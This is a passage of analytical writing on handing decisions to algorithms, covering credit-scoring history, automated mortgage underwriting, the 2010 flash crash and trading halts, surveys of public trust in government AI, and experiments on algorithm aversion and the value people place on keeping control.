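An interest rate affects how much people borrow, but it does not show which of them will repay. For most of the twentieth century, American lenders relied on their staff to judge that. Early department stores had credit offices that interviewed customers, and *'Lending by numbers'* (Marron, 2007) reports that the interviewers noted whether an applicant looked "shifty" or "flashy". They also inspected the neighbourhood and asked local shopkeepers about the applicant. Josh Lauer's history *Creditworthy* (2017) traces the files behind such judgments to the nineteenth century, when credit bureaus began collecting information on ordinary shoppers.

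In 1941 David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, tried a statistical method that a biologist had used to tell species of iris apart by their measurements. He compared past borrowers who had repaid their loans with those who had not, and worked out rules for judging new applicants. Lenders later turned such rules into scorecards. A hypothetical card gives 25 points for owning a home and 10 for renting, 30 for five years in the same job and 5 for less than one year, and 15 for having a telephone, with a pass mark of 50. A tenant with a steady job and a telephone scores 55 and gets the loan. A homeowner with a telephone who has just changed jobs scores 45 and is refused, even if the new job pays twice as much.

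Researchers tested models like this on old records and found that the models would have avoided between 7% and 24% of lenders' bad loans. Lenders were unimpressed, and only one replied when the scoring company Fair Isaac wrote to the 50 biggest American credit grantors in 1958.

Banks that mailed credit cards to huge numbers of strangers could not interview them all. Concern for civil rights also changed the law on lending. In the early 1970s a national commission heard evidence that lenders discriminated against women, especially married women. Congress responded with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and two years later it added race, religion, national origin and age. *Borrowing Equality* (Atkinson 2020) places the act in a line of laws that treated access to loans as a form of equality.

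In its detailed rules, known as Regulation B, the Federal Reserve defined what counted as a statistically sound scoring system and called every other method "judgmental". A lender with a sound system could give points for age as long as it did not mark elderly people down, while a loan officer using her own judgment had much less freedom to consider age. A lender accused of prejudice could also produce the formula and the paperwork. Marron links this to Porter's argument that institutions turn to numbers when outsiders challenge them, as the Army Corps of Engineers did.

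Some people in Congress objected to the remedy. In 1979 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the use of postcodes in credit card decisions, which could shut out Black neighbourhoods without mentioning race. Senator Carl Levin asked William Fair, a founder of Fair Isaac, whether lenders should be free to consider race if it predicted repayment, and Fair said they should. In 1982 Noel Capon, a business professor, argued that lenders should use only facts that help explain whether people repay their debts. He thought refusing people because of a correlation alone went against American traditions of individual responsibility and due process.

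The one lasting concession Capon's side won was that lenders must give refused applicants reasons they can understand, so a correlation is not enough. Marron notes that this made neural networks awkward for lenders to use, even when the networks predicted well. An applicant can learn from her refusal letter that she has "too many recent enquiries", but there is still no one she can persuade to change the decision.

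By 1990, 82% of banks used credit scoring. Marron quotes an estimate that scoring separates good borrowers from bad 20% to 30% better than human judgment, but the estimate comes from a representative of Fair Isaac. The same representative acknowledged that scoring rejects some minorities more often. He thought the formula was correctly picking up unequal incomes and jobs, and that any remedy was a political matter. A lender's records also show only what happened to people it accepted, so a model built from them has no direct evidence about those whom earlier loan officers wrongly refused.

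Hayek's argument fits poorly with this history. A loan officer who had heard that the local mill was about to rehire had the kind of local knowledge Hayek valued in "the man on the spot", while a scorecard lumps people together, as he complained that planners' statistics did. Yet competing private lenders chose the scorecard, partly because it cost less and partly because of the law.

### How the score reached the mortgage

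Mortgage lenders continued to rely mainly on human underwriters until the 1990s. Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces the spread of Fair Isaac's FICO score through the industry to decisions made in the mid-1990s by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-created companies that buy mortgages from lenders and resell them to investors. In 1995, for example, Freddie Mac advised lenders to be particularly cautious with applicants who scored below 620 and to do only a basic review of credit history for those above 660.

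A bank could still lend to someone with a score of 600, but it might not be able to sell the loan. The bank kept formal authority over the mortgage, but much of the real authority moved to the buyers of mortgages. Freddie Mac's automated system assessed 40,000 loans in 1995, and by the early 2000s it was processing 40,000 applications a day, according to *Automated Underwriting*. Bhide (2017) argues that US rules strongly encouraged lenders to use scores, and that this helps explain why Americans bundled and resold far more loans than Europeans did.

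Supporters promised that automated systems would reach people whom lenders had ignored, and *Automated Underwriting* finds evidence consistent with wider access for households on low and moderate incomes. Lenders also began to use scores to price loans. People whom banks would once have refused could now get subprime loans at higher rates, which might be an opportunity or a trap. Many of these loans failed after 2006, and the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, but lenders kept using credit scores.

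### A brake on an automated market

Automation had meanwhile reached the stock exchange, where programs were responding to prices set by other programs. On 6 May 2010, when markets were nervous about Greece's debts, an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report that staff of the two federal market regulators published that September, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

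High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. At one point, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

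At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered, and most shares were back near their earlier prices within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but economists disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

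Regulators let the programs keep trading but tightened the rules for halting trading. Market-wide halts had existed since the crash of 1987, but the fall in 2010 was too small to trigger them. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any of the largest shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes, and they later extended and refined this rule. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has halted the whole market for 15 minutes, unless it happens near the end of the day. There were four such halts in March 2020.

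Trading halts can also make things worse. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, and they ended trading early that day and on 7 January. This was apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the market closed. The authorities dropped the scheme after four trading days. In the United States, nearly 1,300 separate halts on 24 August 2015 made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

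Halting an exchange is tolerable because fifteen minutes without trading does little harm. But when a benefits office stops its program in January, households go without heating until someone decides their cases by hand.

### Living with it, or agreeing to it

American savers in the 1970s came closest to consenting to let the market decide. Their organisations campaigned for the market to set interest rates on savings, and many savers had already moved money out of capped accounts when they could. But they were agreeing to better interest, and nobody had asked them about brokers, subprime loans or an economy that earned two fifths of its profits from finance.

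England's New Poor Law of 1834 deliberately made poor relief worse than low-paid work, so labourers who took jobs at low wages had hardly consented to the terms. The riots against the law are better evidence of what people thought of it than the number who took work. Weber would have counted this as obedience without legitimacy.

Traders accept halts knowing the rules in advance and able to take their money elsewhere. Most loan applicants have less choice. If one bank refuses them because of a low score, their score will probably be much the same at the next, and few people can buy a house with cash. Lenders also depend on the score, because investors and regulators use it to judge the loans. This dependence could keep a mediocre score in use for a long time.

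Applicants do object, but mostly to the information in their files. For several years, most complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau have been about credit reporting, although credit-repair companies generate some of them. People may dispute an unpaid bill that was never theirs because they accept the scoring formula and want it applied to the right facts, or because the law lets them correct the facts but gives them no say over the formula.

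Like lenders, American car insurers use credit information, in their case to set premiums, though some states have stopped them. In 1988, California's voters approved a measure that makes insurers base their prices mainly on driving record, mileage and experience, and insurers there cannot use credit scores. Most of those voters were probably thinking about their premiums and not about scoring, but they did get to vote on how insurers set prices. Loan applicants have not been offered a similar vote on how lenders make decisions.

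## What people say in surveys

Pollsters have asked thousands of people what they think of AI in government. The results appear to conflict, in large part because the pollsters asked different people about different kinds of AI and compared it with different things. In one survey, the most common response was to have no confidence in government AI in any of six respects. In another project, people trusted chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives.

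### Confidence in government AI

In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, added a question about AI to its survey on trust in public institutions. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports the results. Respondents read a short definition of AI, then rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. The OECD counts answers from 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident.

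| Outcome | Share who were confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Respondents were confident about just over two of the six on average. Some 35% were confident about none, 25% about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six.

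The OECD calls the 35% who were confident about none of the items "very skeptical", which is stronger than the scale supports. The group probably includes many people who have no firm view, because someone who answered a neutral 5 to every item is counted in it along with someone who answered 0. On any given item, about a quarter of people took no side, including about one in ten who chose "don't know". On human oversight, for example, 37% were confident, 36% were not, and 27% were neutral or didn't know.

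Many respondents may have known little about AI. Half said they had only a general idea of what it is, and 8% did not know the term. Among people who felt able to explain AI to others, about three in ten were confident about five or six outcomes, compared with about one in ten of those least familiar with it. This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people like it, since people who already like it may read more about it.

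Respondents also seem to have been judging their governments as much as the software. The strongest predictor of confidence was whether they expected the government to regulate new technologies well. People who expected this were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people. The OECD also found that individuals who trusted their national government were more confident, but countries with high trust were not consistently more positive, and in Norway more than 40% of people were not confident about any of the outcomes.

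An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked about a more specific use of AI, helping to process and approve applications for social programmes. Of the respondents, 40% thought this would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were uncertain. However, "help process and approve" could mean anything from sorting the post to deciding who gets paid.

### Where the 58% comes from

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, found what looks like much greater trust. It runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online sessions with about a thousand people each. Its summary of seven rounds, *How the World Lives with AI*, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also ranked above civil servants, faith leaders and corporations, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. When asked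 to compare AI directly with their elected representatives, 37% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf.

Accounts of the 58% figure differ on what it measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the organisers asked people how far they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and asked about other groups separately. This fits Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, which reports that in the fourth round 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, gives nearly the same figures, 58% and 30%.

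Separate ratings of chatbots and representatives don't show how many people trust chatbots more. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust representatives, the share who trust chatbots but not representatives could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how far the two groups overlap. Some people who trust both or neither may also trust one more than the other.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) attaches the 58% to yet another claim, that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This is probably a mistake, because the organisation elsewhere puts agreement with an almost identical statement at 37% or 38%. The organisation's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* pools three rounds and puts trust in chatbots lower, at 50%. Chatbots come out ahead of politicians in all these versions, but the safest summary is that between half and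 three fifths of participants trusted chatbots, and under a third trusted their representatives.

The same participants were much less trusting of the companies that make the chatbots. About 34% trusted these companies, although the question there was whether the companies would "do what is right".

### Who took part

Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research, recruited the participants. As Banks explains on the company's website, Prolific divided the world into regions and gave each a share of places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, for example, so it supplied 8.5% of the sample. Prolific also balanced the sample by country and sex in regions where it had plenty of members. In regions with few members, anyone could join until the places ran out.

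This method represents regions accurately, but not necessarily the people within them. The project has called its participants a "representative sample of the globe". But in its account of the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project describes the exercise as "not a nationally representative opinion poll", because participants need reliable internet access and tend to be urban and at ease online. Two thirds of the participants were under 35.

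Their youth probably explains less than one might expect. In the OECD survey, 24% of people aged 18 to 29 were confident about none of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. But the share confident about five or six was about the same at every age. A young sample should therefore contain fewer sceptics but not many more enthusiasts.

Experience with AI may matter more. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares responses to the same questionnaire from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative panel in late 2024. Although Prolific had matched its sample to the population by age and sex, 64% of that sample had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the other group. The Prolific sample also saw less risk in AI. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and differences in age, income,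 politics and exposure to AI did not reliably explain why. The test covered only Americans and asked about their moral and social views of AI, particularly sentient AI, so its results can't be used to correct the 58%. But they suggest that a nationally representative sample would have trusted chatbots less.

The surveys' results also differ because they cover different regions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Prolific's quotas give Asia a large share of the places in its sample, whereas most OECD members are in Europe.

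### Advising and deciding

Political scientists have studied how much support for AI depends on the job people imagine it doing. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024. They asked how far respondents supported using AI to help members of parliament decide better, and how far they supported "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". They also asked about office work in the same survey, and published those answers separately in *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026). Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

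| Use of AI | Average, UK | Average, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Helping members of parliament decide | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Deciding in place of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support falls at each step in both countries. In Britain the steepest drop is at the last step, from AI that advises politicians to AI that replaces them. Nearly four in five British respondents rejected replacement outright, and almost half gave the lowest possible answer even to AI that only helps members of parliament. Of the eight averages, only the one for routine paperwork in Japan is above the midpoint.

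Unlike the OECD, Pickering and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis. This removed a quarter of the British sample and makes opinion look firmer than it was. Even if none of the missing people objected to AI taking politicians' decisions, nearly three in five of all those surveyed in Britain rejected it completely. The mention of robots may also have put some people off.

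The ninth Global Dialogue, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, found the same divide in a group much friendlier to AI. Again, more than a third (36.6%) agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Almost half (49.7%) preferred to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues.

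These answers are consistent if people think competence alone doesn't give anyone the right to decide. The organisers tested this by asking participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many participants in every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. Weizenbaum made a similar argument fifty years ago, though people who hold this view have probably never read him.

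Advice and decisions are harder to tell apart in an actual office. A survey respondent who approves of AI that helps officials has probably not imagined an overloaded caseworker who signs whatever it advises. The polls show who people want to hold formal authority, but they are weak evidence of how people would react if AI made the decisions in practice.

### AI compared with what

Suppose a voter rates her government's AI at 4 out of 10 and her member of parliament at 2. On the OECD's scale, she is not confident in AI, but if a pollster asks whether AI could decide better than her representative, she says yes. Her answers are consistent, because the OECD asked about AI on its own and the pollster asked her to compare it with someone she rates lower.

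In the best-known early poll of this kind, IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries in January 2019. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for decisions about how to run their country. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, the head of the university's research centre thought this probably had to do with growing mistrust of politicians. General enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation, because 70% of respondents said that unchecked innovation could do more harm than good. The article describes respondents in one place as preferring that AI make policy decisions and in another as preferring that AI "guide" them, a difference that mattered a great deal to people in Britain and Japan five years later.

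Neither IE University nor the Global Dialogues compared AI with the official who would otherwise handle a case, which is the comparison that matters for the benefits office. A resident with a low opinion of her member of parliament may still think well of her caseworker, or may never have met a caseworker.

Comparing chatbots with politicians is awkward for another reason. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls it "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison", since a chatbot is an attentive companion that is always available, and a politician usually isn't. People who say they trust their chatbot are thinking of something they have used and can close if they dislike the answer. The OECD asked about things government agencies "could" do with AI in the future, which most respondents had to imagine, and they could not simply stop dealing with an agency if they disliked its decision.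 Someone could consistently trust a chatbot's advice on a tenancy agreement and still not want a similar program to decide on their housing benefit.

Polls about the pace of AI leave out the comparison. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 19% were content with its pace and 16% were not sure. Such figures can change by several points depending on the wording and timing of the question. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), 71% of Democrats, 59% of Independents and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but about three weeks earlier, 71% of all Americans had said so in response to a similar question.

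These polls are good evidence of unease about AI in general, but weak evidence about who should make a specific decision, such as whether to grant a heating allowance. A person who wants AI to slow down may be worried about jobs, fraud or her children, and may still prefer a program to the caseworker who lost her last application.

### Distrust that looks like consent

In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse observed that people who are fed up with politicians can sound as if they want to do without politics. They argued that most Americans have no strong views on most policies and assume that everyone shares the same broad goals. When politicians argue and bargain, these Americans suspect them of serving themselves or special interests. They don't want to do the work themselves, and would rather leave decisions to people who have nothing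 to gain from them and step in only if something goes badly wrong. The title compares this arrangement to a stealth aircraft because democratic procedures would still exist but people would rarely notice them.

The book draws on a 1998 national survey in which 86% of Americans agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 60% agreed that compromise in politics really means selling out one's principles. Far fewer thought the government would run better if it left decisions to unelected, independent experts (31%) or to successful business people (32%).

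People who think this way might see an AI system as the ideal decision-maker because it has no career to protect and no donors to please. If a pollster asks them to choose between AI and politicians, some will pick AI because it isn't a politician. The rankings in the Global Dialogues fit this explanation, because chatbots ranked above elected representatives but below family doctors, who are human and trusted.

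The surveys don't suggest that distrust of government also creates a real demand for rule by machines. If it did, the people who distrust government most should be the keenest on AI that makes decisions. Pickering and colleagues found no clear relationship in Britain between trust in government and support for AI taking politicians' decisions. In Japan, people who trusted the government were more supportive, and the OECD found the same pattern for government AI in general. Pickering and colleagues also cite research in Germany by Pascal König, published in 2023, which found that people with populist views tended to be sceptical of AI in politics, while people who judged democracy mainly by its results were more open to it. This last group resembles Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's Americans, though its members are not necessarily angry.

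One explanation is that people who think politicians are corrupt also distrust any AI that those politicians buy and control. When the question is about "AI" in the abstract, their distrust lowers only their rating of politicians. The OECD asked about AI used by government agencies, so their distrust of the government lowered their rating of the AI too.

The main criticism of stealth democracy is that people who seem to want no part in politics are often just disgusted with politics as it is. Michael Neblo and four colleagues argued this in 2010 in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*. They invited Americans to discuss policy online with their own member of Congress, and found that the people most willing to take part were often those put off by ordinary party politics. Large majorities also agreed with statements the researchers wrote to point the other way, such as that officials should debate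 thoroughly before making major changes. Many people apparently agree both that politicians should talk less and that they should debate thoroughly, so agreement with either statement is poor evidence of how people want to be governed.

The ninth Global Dialogue gives the critics some support. Almost half of the participants (48.7%) said one of the main reasons they stayed out of community decisions was that their view would not change anything. But only 12.1% wanted someone or something else to decide for them, and most of those preferred a human to an AI. Most participants (77.2%) said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. Promising this in a survey is easy, though, and people who sign up for online discussions about democracy may be unusually willing to attend a meeting.

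## What people choose in experiments

In many experiments, participants choose who will make a decision, and researchers pay them according to how it turns out. This gives participants a reason to choose carefully that poll respondents don't have. Researchers can also make sure that everyone knows the same facts, such as how often a program is right. The results still seem to conflict, partly because it is easy to confuse whether people prefer a human to a machine with whether they want to give up the decision at all.

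Suppose a caseworker refuses to hand her difficult files to a program that makes fewer mistakes than she does. She may distrust software, but if she would also refuse to hand them to an expert colleague, she wants to keep the decision herself. To tell which reason applies, a researcher would have to let her choose between keeping the files, giving them to the colleague and giving them to the program. Many experiments leave out one of these options.

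### A human or a machine

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for preferring a human's decision or advice to an algorithm's even when the algorithm does at least as well. In some of their experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do and chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) summarises the finding as people forgiving AI's errors less readily than human ones.

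Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after receiving advice. They revised it more when they believed the advice came from an algorithm.

These findings are compatible. The participants in 2019 had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they were taking advice, so they kept the final say. But the two labels encouraged researchers to ask which attitude people really have, and by 2025 there were enough experiments for meta-analyses.

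Both of the large meta-analyses published that year report Cohen's d. This is the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to humans, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual responses vary. A negative d means people preferred humans. For example, if people rate advice from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a d of −0.21 means they rate AI advice about 0.3 points lower than human advice. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of AI about 56% of the time. With a d of −0.50, this rises to about 64%.

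*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, people had a small preference for humans over AI (d = −0.21). Responses to AI were more negative in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged the AI's competence. The effects were smaller in more realistic studies, so some of the aversion in the older literature may come from artificial set-ups.

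Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why results differ from task to task. They combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, covering 93 kinds of decision. They expected people to prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to take account of them as individuals. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50).

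The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate figures for the four combinations. The ones below leave out eight outliers.

| How people see the task | Average d | Range expected to cover 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
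| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

People unsurprisingly prefer a human when they think the AI is worse, but the second row shows that they can prefer a human even when they think the AI is better. According to MIT, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large sets of data, but resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. In the benefits office, a cleaner on steady wages might be happy for a program to check her form, while the roofer would want a person to consider how winter affects his income.

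The ranges in the table are so wide that even under the conditions most favourable to AI, a new study could easily find a slight preference for humans. The framework therefore explains part of the variation between studies but would not reliably predict the result of the next one.

The evidence is also old. The supplement lists no article from after 2022, so nearly all of the participants answered before ChatGPT came out that November. Since Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had almost disappeared in recent years, −0.50 probably overstates how averse people are now. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Both results depend on which experiments researchers happened to run with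 robots, so neither is very secure.

### What people pay to keep control

Most of these studies compared AI with another person and did not measure whether people wanted to hand over the decision at all. Economists had been studying this question separately, usually without machines. They use the term "control premium" for the expected payoff a person gives up to keep a decision.

The wish to control a decision for its own sake is hard to measure because people can have other good reasons not to delegate to an agent. They may dislike the risk, care about what the agent earns, or think the agent will be lazy. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) describes an experiment designed to separate these reasons from the wish for control.

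A principal and an agent share a project that can succeed or fail. Whoever is in charge chooses between two versions of it and sets an effort level from 0 to 100. That number is also the percentage chance of success, and the person in charge gives up points for the effort. In one game, the principal earns 220 points from a success if she chooses her favourite version and 190 if the agent chooses his. If the project fails, she earns 100 either way.

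Suppose she keeps control and puts in an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She can expect 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points. She pays nothing for the agent's effort, so if he is in charge, chooses his own version and puts in an effort of 40, she can also expect 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points. If she cares only about her expected earnings, she should therefore delegate when his effort is at least 40.

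She sets this minimum without knowing how much effort he has chosen. If his effort meets it, a computer gives him the decision. She has no reason to misstate her minimum, because setting it too high could leave her in charge when she would rather delegate, and setting it too low could give him the decision when she would rather keep it.

Suppose she sets the minimum at 60. Delegating at that level would bring her 154 points on average, so she is demanding 18 points more than she expects from keeping control. This might be a control premium, but it might also reflect her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings.

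In the second part of the experiment, the researchers therefore show her the same gambles with no mention of projects, agents or control. One has the chances and payoffs she would face if she kept the decision, and the other has those she would face if the agent only just met her minimum. For each gamble, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. She doesn't know that the gambles come from her earlier choices, but her feelings about risk and other people's earnings still affect both amounts. She had set her minimum so that the two situations were equally attractive to her when control was at stake. If she now asks for a larger payment in place of the second gamble, the difference measures what control was worth to her.

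The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, priced the delegation gambles 16.7% higher on average, and 83% of them put a positive value on control. The gap in expected payoffs was smaller, at 7.1%, and is closer to what people usually mean by a control premium. Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of control.

Bartling and colleagues tested other explanations. People who were more afraid of losses did not value control more. Participants also did not seem to believe that personal involvement brings luck, since 91% would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payments. Confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain the result, because participants' minimums moved in the expected direction when the payoffs changed.

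People valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to their own. This complicates the Ally Principle, because an agent with similar aims is the safest to trust, but the principal may also enjoy making the decision herself more when the agent shares her aims. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making a decision if it also benefits somebody else.

### When the agent is a program

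In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the experiment in France and Japan to find out why people value control. Some principals faced a human agent. Others faced a bot with no human behind it, so keeping the decision neither gave them power over another person nor spared them anyone's interference. A third group faced a bot that decided on behalf of a human who could do nothing.

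Principals who faced only the bot still valued control at about 37 points in France and 41 in Japan. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people wanted to carry out their own decisions, and they found no significant sign that people wanted power over others or independence from them. People in France valued control about as much with a human agent as with a bot, while people in Japan valued it about twice as much with the bot. The bot chose its effort at random, so it was not an expert adviser, but the results show that people will pay to keep a decision even when no other person would get it.

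A simpler experiment shows how this affects earnings. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, had people in London choose between pairs of coloured shapes. In one block of trials, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one nothing; in another, the wrong shape lost £10. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 rounds, participants could let an algorithm choose for them, knowing its success rate and fee. When the right shape earned £10, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 would earn them about £7 a round, compared with £5 if they chose for themselves.

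The researchers made delegating to the algorithm the better choice in half the rounds, but the 50 participants in the analysis delegated in only 29%. They kept the decision almost half the time when they should have delegated, and delegated only about 5% of the time when they should have kept it. These mistakes cost them an average of about 70p a round.

Overconfidence explains only part of this. Participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. After allowing for that belief, an algorithm's expected earnings had to be an estimated £2.50 higher than a participant's own before that person was as likely to delegate as not, and £3.53 higher in rounds where people could only lose money. Participants also estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right choice about delegating, so they apparently knew that keeping control was costing them money.

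This experiment had no human adviser, so some of the reluctance could have been algorithm aversion. An earlier experiment by Owens and colleagues, which involved no algorithm, makes that less likely to be the whole explanation. As Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe it, participants could bet that either they or a human partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. They gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings.

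*Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, found that most people valued making a choice for themselves even when it brought them no other benefit, but that a substantial minority preferred not to choose. In an experiment described by the Swiss economics institute TWI in *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, most participants were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them if it picked the one with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer delegated to an algorithm designed to predict, from their past choices, what they would have chosen themselves. People may delegate more readily when they can easily understand what the algorithm is meant to do, but some participants may also have disliked having their past choices used.

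### Keeping the decision or choosing an agent

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' pay depended on their decisions. Each participant said how willing they were to delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

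Without the human agent, this experiment would have looked like another demonstration of algorithm aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf think apparent distrust of AI may come more from a general wish to decide for oneself. If so, showing caseworkers more accuracy figures might do little to persuade them to use a program, and letting them adjust its results might work better. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2018, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly.

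In *Rise of the Machines* (2022), Cindy Candrian and Anne Scherer found that participants were more willing to delegate to AI than to a person, especially when the decision could lead to losses. Together with the hiring and forecasting experiments, this finding is fairly good evidence that reluctance to delegate is not mainly a reaction to machines. The Japanese results point the other way, though, so people are not always more willing to delegate to a machine.

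One person's wish for control can also cost others money. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people could use AI as an adviser, as a coach or as a delegate that negotiated for them. Those who refused to delegate reduced their own gains and made worse offers to the other players. Some participants who preferred the adviser said they liked having "full control", while others rejected AI because they did not trust bots. *Choose Your Agent* treats both reasons as signs of algorithm aversion, although people who want full control might refuse a human delegate too.

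*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested how people weigh control against a better result. In three online experiments, each with about 210 participants, people chose between a human expert and an algorithm. In one, they imagined investing part of their income. Each option promised a return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the participant the final say or moved the money automatically. The researchers varied these features separately for the human and the algorithm. In another, participants had a real £1 to invest. In the third, they imagined using a dating service that was either 75% or 95% accurate.

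Participants gave their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

| Average preference | Imagined investment | Real £1 investment | Imagined dating service |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 3.75 | 4.09 | 3.50 |
| Algorithm offers the better result | 4.97 | 5.11 | 4.19 |
| Algorithm offers the worse result | 2.57 | 3.07 | 2.89 |
| Algorithm leaves the final say to the user | 3.99 | No significant effect | 4.36 |
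| Algorithm decides alone | 3.49 | No significant effect | 2.66 |

People had no clear preference between the human and the algorithm for investing, and slightly preferred the human for dating. Returns mattered far more than control in both investment experiments, and control made no significant difference when real money was at stake. In the dating experiment, control mattered more than accuracy.

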